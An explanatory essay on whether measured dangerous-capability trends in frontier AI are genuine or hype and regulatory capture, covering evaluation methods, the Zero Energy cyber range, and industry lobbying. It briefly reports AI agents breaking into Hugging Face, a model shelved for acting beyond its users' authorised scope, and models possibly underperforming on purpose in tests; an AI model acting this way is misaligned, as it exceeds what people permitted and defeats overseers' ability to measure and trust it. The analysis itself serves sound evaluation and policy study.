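# Are measured dangerous-capability trends in frontier AI models real, or a product of hype and regulatory capture?

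## What exactly is in dispute?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 the class includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. Developers, government bodies and non-profit groups test each new generation for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and acting for long stretches without supervision. They report that these abilities are improving. Critics say the alarm is advertising, or that large AI companies are using it to obtain rules that will keep smaller rivals out.

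On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never did. Eight months earlier, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion" in a post that the news site NewsX reproduced.

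LeCun was writing about a different model, long before the December test. But the two statements would not contradict each other even if they concerned the same model, because AISI described what some software did on a simulated network, while LeCun described how people had reacted to a company's announcement. Much of the public argument is likewise between people making claims about different things.

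### The vocabulary of testing

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if a model exercised it without human control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think-tank, adds that even an impressive skill is dangerous only if it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

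A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability, not whether the model would use it unprompted or whether the maker lets the public use it. Testers therefore often disable the model's safeguards, meaning the refusals and filters in the public version. AISI did this for Zero Energy, so the result does not describe what an ordinary subscriber could get the models to do.

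The result matters in practice because safeguards do not always stay in place. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove the refusals. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, an ability now restricted by one company's filters will be available without them within a year.

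Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through their choice of prompts, software tools, number of attempts and computing budget. It can greatly change the results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In the original run of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug). When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better surrounding software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

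A human baseline is how well or how fast people with a stated level of skill do the same tasks. A model's score of 40% means little without knowing whether a specialist would score 30% or 95%.

### Three kinds of test

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, on subjects such as virology or network security. Testers can put the same questions to every model and to human experts, which makes it easy to compare model generations. The sets measure knowledge, or something close to it. If the questions were in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, its score partly reflects memory. Even an uncontaminated score is limited evidence of how a model will do on real tasks. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60% of a standard set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come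 from the set. This is a concern about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after.

Agent tasks come closer to the activity itself. The tester gives the model a goal, a computer with tools and some time, and checks whether it reached the goal. Some tasks isolate one skill, while others, such as the simulated networks known as cyber ranges, require the model to combine many. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it, which is weaker evidence than timing them would be. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, so its score can look modest or impressive depending on whether the tester counts completed attacks or steps.

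An agent task's weakness is whatever its builders left out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the omissions in Zero Energy. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion. It was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

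Neither kind of test shows whether a model helps a person do harm. To measure that, researchers run trials in which one group works with the model and another with ordinary resources such as the internet. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. CSIS cites two such studies in biology, with very different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had the internet alone. If, for example, one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly over half would have succeeded with the model. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and the researchers found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed its stages.

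Trials of this sort provide the most direct evidence about harm, but they are slow and expensive, and newer models may be out before researchers finish one. A finding of "no significant effect" can also mean that the effect was real but too small for a trial of that size to detect.

### What a single result can establish

A model's success on a task shows that it can do that task under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI catastrophe, call this a lower bound on the model's ability.

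Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% on that network would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the perfect record is compatible with a model that fails one time in five. All twelve runs also took place on one network, so they cannot show how much the success rate would vary from one company's network to another.

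A model's failure on a test establishes much less, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that to infer safety from a failure, testers must assume that they have thought of all the relevant ways to do harm, that they have drawn out enough of the model's ability, and that any dangerous model would be able to do the test task. The second assumption is harder to guarantee if a model can deliberately underperform.

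This last assumption is easy to get backwards. A model's failure at a task is reassuring only if the task is *necessary* for the harm, while success proves danger only if the task is nearly *sufficient* for it. Designing a test that meets either condition is hard, and a test can easily meet neither.

Nor does a success or a failure give the probability of harm. A rough piece of accounting shows what is missing:

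added harm ≈ number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

Zero Energy estimates only one of the quantities here, the success rate with the model, and does so on a network that nobody was defending. It does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how well they would do without the model. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

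AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is compatible with Haigh's caution. The models might well do better in that simulation with a bigger budget or better tools, so the result is a lower bound on their ability there, but not on how often they would succeed against a company whose security team is watching.

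### Regulatory capture and hype

"Regulatory capture" has an older sense and a more radical one. In the older sense, an agency meant to restrain an industry gradually comes to serve it. The agency hires from the industry, depends on it for information and ends up sharing its view of what is reasonable.

The economist George Stigler made the more radical claim in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, *seek* regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A government can offer firms subsidies, price supports, restrictions on substitutes and, perhaps most valuable, control over the entry of new competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. A protective rule brings a large gain to each of a few firms and a small loss to each of millions of customers,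 so the firms lobby for it and the customers mostly don't notice.

Critics of the AI companies usually mean regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, since the licensing body they fear does not yet exist. In August 2026, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected to a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release. He predicted it would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article hostile to the company.

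Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, argued in a 1983 article that a rule can have moral supporters as well as the self-interested ones Stigler described. His names for the two groups, "bootleggers and Baptists", come from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because they had no legal competition that day. The two groups did not need to conspire. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also benefited the bootleggers.

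In the AI case, the Baptists could be researchers who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers could be companies rich enough to bear the cost of compliance. A single company might well include people with each motive. But evidence that some supporters of regulation would profit from it doesn't establish whether regulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Hype means claims about a product's powers that go beyond the evidence, including claims that the product is dangerous. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the accusations against the companies but describes one version, in which they exaggerate the danger so that customers will conclude that an AI smart enough to kill everyone is smart enough for their office work. Other versions accuse the companies of distracting the public from present harms or seeking regulatory capture.

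Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, observed in 2021 that critics can advertise a company's product by accepting its account of what the product can do and then warning of terrible consequences. He called this "criti-hype", and Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* applied the word to Anthropic's announcement. The complaint is reasonable when people repeat claims that nobody has checked, but much less so when they test the product first.

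### The four claims

Arguments about whether the danger is "real" tend to run together four separate claims:

1. Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations have risen from one model generation to the next.
2. The rise reflects real ability, and is not a by-product of how people test.
3. The ability adds real harm, beyond what people could have done without the models.
4. The rules that companies and others propose in response serve the public and not the incumbents.

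Scores can rise without any improvement in the models. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose fourteenfold when testers gave the same model new tools. If they had tested the old model with the old tools and its successor with the new ones, the results would have shown a large jump between generations, and some or all of it would have come from the tools.

A real ability can add little harm. Writing a sound virology protocol is a real skill, yet help with the writing may not get a novice through the laboratory work. Sceptics make a similar point about hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, records their observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. (This is weaker than it sounds, since it leaves room for smaller harms and for later ones.)

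A real harm can also lead to a bad rule. Suppose AI-assisted break-ins double and a legislature responds by requiring a licence that only the largest developers can afford, while the attackers keep using open-weight models from abroad. The public would get no protection, and the incumbents would lose some competitors. Sacks's position is at least consistent on this point, since one can take the threat seriously and still oppose the rules that Anthropic wants. In April 2026, he said that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", as The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) reported.

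### Motive and accuracy

The companies do have motives to exaggerate. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that their warnings came as both needed to raise money before listing on the stock market. That is a good reason to discount what they say about their own products, and we can estimate fairly precisely by how much.

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have spoken differently had the facts been different. In the usual notation:

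odds after hearing the statement = odds before × P(statement | true) ÷ P(statement | false)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company would announce a "dangerous" model 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 80% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so a listener who began at 50% should move to about 53%. The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to drop below 50%. Concluding from the company's motive that the model is harmless would make sense only if the company were more likely to make the announcement about a harmless model than about a dangerous one.

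A measurement is different because its outcome depends much less on what anyone wants. AISI put the models on its own network and checked whether they recovered a particular administrator's password hash. OpenAI's plans to go public don't affect whether the hash is correct. Someone who doubts the result has to find a fault in the test or in the inference from it, such as an unrepresentative network, leaked answers or too few runs. A motive is a good reason to look for such faults, but it doesn't show that the test or the inference is flawed.

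The same standard applies to people who downplay the danger. Jensen Huang, who called the worries "made up" (Martindale, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, 2026), runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's trends report is meant to "cut through hype and misinformation", but testers with good intentions can still build a poor test.

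All this depends on other people being able to repeat the measurement. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, but outsiders need the company's permission to test a closed one, at least without its safeguards. When a developer reports a score on its own private test for a model nobody else may examine, readers have to take its word, and they again have reason to discount the claim because of the company's motives. They have the same reason to be wary of what a company chooses to publish, since it can mislead by selecting among accurate numbers.

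## Who says the danger is hype or regulatory capture, and does the companies' conduct fit?

People accused AI companies of using alarm as advertising years before any model could break into a network. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly fluent text, and held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Several machine-learning researchers complained that OpenAI was courting the press and that outsiders couldn't check its claims. The fear did not come true, but the lack of misuse after a cautious release is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at once.

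Accusations of regulatory capture became common in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. When senators asked where to set the threshold, he suggested the ability to persuade people or influence their beliefs. Gallagher objected in *Why AI Panic is Not About Safety* that a simple chatbot could do that, and concluded that the industry wanted regulation only on its own terms. Days after the hearing, Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict, then said it had no plans to leave. Soon after, he and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

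The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* collected the critics' replies. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, said that talk of extinction makes the product seem more powerful. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called such talk a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problems regulation should solve. She added that the systems were not changing in any fundamental way, only getting more data and parameters. That claim about the technology could be wrong even if she was right about the companies' use of fear.

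Sacks, a venture capitalist before he advised the White House, turned the complaint into a sustained campaign against Anthropic. In May 2025 he said that job losses and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic had exaggerated them beyond the evidence and had an agenda. By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. He said models would wait in line for approval while China got ahead.

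The argument reached many more people in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman agreed. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China. The Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, asked analysts and former government evaluators what the companies stood to gain. Their answers included public favour, investors' money and a say in the industry's rules.

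### Four versions of the charge

The critics agree that the companies profit from the alarm, but they disagree about whom the companies are trying to influence.

In the advertising version of the argument, claims of danger are aimed at customers. Bender's remark fits this version, as does the idea that a dangerous AI must be good at office work.

In the investor version of the argument, companies call for caution to convince the stock market that they are careful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls seemed meant to curry favour with investors before the listings. He thought a reputation for safety could also draw capital and computing power away from smaller competitors.

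The distraction version of the argument is that talk of future dangers draws the attention of the public and the press away from current problems. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said in 2023 that science-fiction scenarios distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made much the same complaint in 2026 and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

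Finally, in the barriers version, the companies want legislators to pass rules that competitors can't afford or obey. This is Sacks's main accusation, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) sets out the economics. An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up can't. Liability grows with the damage a product does, so it would cost the largest companies most. The column cites Amodei's September essay, which asked for audits but left out liability, as a sign of this motive.

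These versions partly conflict. A company trying to distract the public wants less regulation of its present products, while one trying to build a barrier wants more regulation of its own or other companies' products. A company could want both, with strict rules for exotic dangers and none for ordinary ones, but a critic who claims this has to show which rules the company sought.

Some people who think the danger is real also accuse the companies of manipulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution was dissipating the political will to do something useful. The critics have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups promote the capture story because they want AI left unregulated. Sacks is a venture capitalist, though none of this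 shows that he is wrong about Anthropic.

### Alexander's three replies

In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that all these stories are clearly false. His reasons were that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. He also lists people who gave up money or position to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

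This is good evidence that people can come to fear AI without being paid to. It is weaker evidence on whether outsiders worry as much as insiders, since Alexander gives no comparable figure for company staff. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he resigned. Townhall's column also disputes how independent the activists are, noting that two early Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, finance much of the AI safety movement and that Coxon once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. These ties might explain why some organisations exist and why Coxon's post spread so fast, but they can't plausibly explain the answers of hundreds of academics with no connection to either man.

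The survey has a different limitation for this dispute, because researchers were forecasting what AI might eventually do, not judging whether current models can break into a defended network. A researcher could answer 10% to the forecasting question and still think the latest cyber evaluation was badly designed.

Alexander's second reply is well documented. Amodei took part in a long written debate about superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They are very unlikely to have invented the fear to sell shares in 2026.

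But the same post by Altman also asked for regulation, which ideally would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He founded a laboratory soon afterwards, and presumably counted it among the good guys. So the early record supports his sincerity, but also shows that he wanted selective rules from the start. Sincere beliefs can also be useful to a company. Investors may prefer founders whose honest convictions happen to make the product sound important, so the company can benefit without anyone lying.

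Critics reasonably question the sincerity of people who build something they think might end humanity. Bender did so in 2023. Sacks did so in 2026, telling CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make AI safe or let someone else lead the company, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that other people will build powerful AI anyway, that the risk depends on how it is built, and that a leading company can get competitors to copy its precautions. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the leading companies' precautions are still inadequate. Amodei's argument is at least coherent, but it would also appeal to someone who simply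 wanted to run a leading AI company.

Amodei could sincerely believe everything he writes and still overestimate his models, and people who spend their careers on a danger may be especially likely to see it in ambiguous results. His sincerity doesn't settle the question of regulation either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't think the leading company should decide how fast the whole industry moves.

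Events in 2026 give a good deal of support to Alexander's third reply. Telling people that your product may kill them is a risky way to get friendly regulation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders answered Amodei's latest proposals with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A company that sells frontier models would be unlikely to want such a ban. In polls, most Americans said they wanted AI development to slow or stop. But firms do sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and if this was a strategy, it did not stop Anthropic from becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. The reply makes a deliberate plot less likely but does not rule one out.

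### Advertising and the products nobody could buy

If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect the companies to publicize dangers that make their products look impressive, and then sell those products. Holding a product back for a while could also fit, since scarcity makes people curious. Critics made this argument about GPT-2, and later about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

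The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to fit into this account. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. A business customer might be excited to hear that a model is too good at hacking, but is unlikely to want one that does things nobody asked for. OpenAI also lost, or at least postponed, the revenue from the release.

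The shelving still doesn't prove altruism. Sacks himself had pointed out two weeks earlier, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. On that reasoning, OpenAI was declining to ship a defective product. This self-interest counts against the advertising explanation about as strongly as altruism would, because either motive assumes that OpenAI believed its own test results.

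The companies' treatment of employees also fits the hype explanation poorly. A company using danger as advertising would want its engineers to describe how dangerously powerful their work is. According to thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the companies instead discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, and Anthropic is particularly restrictive. When the research group Palisade published interviews about such fears, former employees were over-represented. This isn't decisive, since a firm might simply want to control its message, but it suggests that management sees frightened employees as a problem rather than a source of publicity.

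### The stock-market listing

The financial stakes are large. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and raised over $107 billion including a private placement, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The higher figures in some headlines come from the first day's trading, when the shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, valuing it at nearly $1.8 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined holding at about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, so a 1% change from that price would change the value of their holding by about $1.5 billion.

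The investor version is right that the warnings grew louder shortly before the listing, but they also grew louder just after the Hugging Face break-in. The timing therefore fits both a company courting investors and one reacting to events. The high share price shows that the warnings did not scare investors off, but it is weak evidence that the warnings attracted them. The company's revenue for the first half of the year had risen 1,300%, to $16.3 billion, which alone could explain investors' enthusiasm.

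A promise to slow down could raise or lower the share price, because a slower schedule would reduce what Anthropic spends on training but give competitors time to catch up. Townhall also cites a CNBC report that the company's filing would list the public backlash against AI as a risk. That disclosure is very weak evidence of sincerity, because securities law requires a company to disclose such risks whether or not its executives worry about them.

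Amodei's conduct after the listing is slightly more informative. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would not bend "to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, but that was an easy promise to make. Eleven days later he asked Congress to let the government stop the training of models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards. If he had only been preparing the market for a share sale, he could have stopped talking about the danger once the sale was over. But the founders still hold most of their shares and Anthropic will want to raise more capital, so the incentive remains. OpenAI, which investors expect to list next, cannot yet be judged in the same way.

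### Present harms

The distraction version fits the companies' conduct better. It predicts that they will propose rules for catastrophes but not for ordinary damage, which is roughly what Anthropic proposed in the autumn of 2026. The news site Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud would not count. The same article reports that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying for data-centre development in California, so the company has something to gain if people worry about bioweapons instead of power stations.

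A narrow bill may still be sincere. A legislator who wants to prevent catastrophes has good reasons to leave fraud to other laws, and Anthropic said that its draft left states free to protect children. The company has also picked fights over concrete harms. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon work after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company trying to keep the public from thinking about military AI would have avoided that dispute.

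If the companies did intend a distraction, it hasn't worked well. According to the Korea Times, resentment of data centres helped the Democrats in the November elections. But failure doesn't disprove the intention. It also doesn't answer Raji's original point that policymakers have limited attention and were giving too much of it to this danger, which could be true even if nobody planned it.

### Barriers and the state laws

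The barriers version makes the clearest predictions, because legislation leaves a record of who supported or opposed each bill. If large developers want rules that keep out small developers, they should support laws that are expensive to obey and apply to everyone.

The first big test was California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue those who did not. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

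This counts against the view that the big companies as a group want strict rules. A little over a year after Altman suggested licensing to the Senate, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such matters belonged to the federal government. The company may have sincerely disliked having fifty different state laws, or it may have preferred a federal regulator it could influence, or no regulator at all. The same explanations could apply to its September 2026 call for mandatory national rules, reported by Reuters.

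The laws that followed required less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz financed a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act.

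Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 has the same threshold. This matters a great deal to the fixed-cost argument. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million in annual sales, but about 0.006% for Anthropic, whose sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The audit would be a formidable barrier for the start-up, but the threshold exempts it. A company just above the threshold would pay about 1% of its revenue.

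So Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it was trying to crush start-ups. It is also weak evidence of self-sacrifice, because the company already published much of what the law requires. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its real safety policy, which suggests that a company can satisfy such a law without changing much. A company would have endorsed the bill whether it sincerely wanted safety or just wanted easy credit for seeking it.

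California's SB 813 fits the regulatory-capture argument better. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom promoted the idea as a way to get expert oversight quickly. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, and developers would be swapping an unpredictable liability for a predictable fee. That is close to the exchange Sacks and Townhall warn about.

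### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft that Politico published in October 2026 tells us more about what Anthropic wanted, because the company had written it for a few congressional offices and not for the public. Its main terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, were these:

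- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.
- Evaluators registered with the department would examine developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developers could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
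- Federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The barriers version would not predict this. A company hoping to use the government against its competitors would presumably want a regulator with wide powers and a low threshold for using them. Here the threshold is high, and the regulator must go through a judge to act against a developer. A result like the one from Zero Energy, on a simulated network with no defenders, would probably not have been enough by itself to block anything.

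Safety advocates were furious for that reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft put business interests first and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft was usually compared with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced that summer. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the draft stronger than that bill on transparency, weaker on enforcement and more damaging to state laws. He concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

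Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft pretty reasonable. He thought it was better than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information but weaker on the power to make rules and on emergency shutdowns. He suggested an innocent reason for the weaknesses: a president could abuse those powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since besides the Pentagon ban, the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

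Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a translation of earlier proposals that did not include everything the company wanted. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his promise to revise the section on state laws and his statement that the draft preserved state common law on liability. Amodei took a firmer line in his November essay, writing that federal rules should mostly be a floor that states could exceed and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. On paper, that removes Townhall's best evidence from September. Sacks was unimpressed and asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for.

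That is a fair question. The public position became tougher after the leak, which is what we would expect from a company correcting a mistake and also from one that had been caught. Congress has not voted on either text. If Anthropic spends its lobbying money on the version in the essay, the charitable reading will look much better. (It has plenty to spend, and in the first half of 2026 it laid out more on lobbying Congress than in all of 2025.)

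Scholarly work on capture makes the draft look worse than Sacks's theory does. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. A 2025 article in *AI & Society*, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that safety rules are especially open to exploitation by powerful incumbents.

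If capture means weak rules that the industry helped to write, Anthropic's draft and the opposition to SB 1047 are decent candidates. So is the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It promises internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, so it keeps nobody out of the market, though it may persuade legislators that they can wait. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency and preferred to choose their evaluators and set the terms of the audits. But capture in this sense gives no reason to think the danger is invented, because a company that wants weak rules would do better to play the danger down.

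### Open-weight models and chips

The barriers version is stronger when the competitor is Meta or a Chinese developer rather than a start-up. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. According to Townhall's column, Meta's weak point is that it gives away open-weight models, which the column estimates are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

A rule that allows the release of a dangerous model only with adequate safeguards would restrict open-weight models most, because their users can remove the safeguards. This is both the safety argument for the rule and the reason closed developers would profit from it. Anthropic's support for such a rule therefore doesn't alone show whether the company is motivated by safety or profit.

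Sacks made a narrower complaint in July 2026, reported in ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said that labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual-property theft would scare off the American firms that build on them. He named the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, which had both used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Anthropic has a direct interest here because it sells its own coding assistant.

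Amodei's November proposals include further measures against foreign competitors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, an end to remote Chinese access to data centres, and tougher measures against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Wilcox (2026) treats Anthropic's campaign for chip controls as part of an effort to rig the industry in its favour. The controls would hurt Chinese rivals, but they would also reduce sales for Nvidia, which supplies chips to Anthropic and is one of its investors, so Anthropic is annoying a partner it needs. This conduct fits capture at least as well as it fits sincere concern, and I would discount Anthropic's own account more heavily here than on any other part of its programme.

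### Sacks's own test

In September, Sacks proposed a test of the companies' motives. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down whenever they liked, without permission from Washington or an antitrust exemption. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that demanding their preferred regulations first would show everyone they were after regulatory capture.

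The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that no competitor would catch up. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while the safety benefit depends on what its competitors do. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few months later, the careful company has given up its lead and protected the public for only those few months. This is the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone, and a company can have it without wanting to form a cartel.

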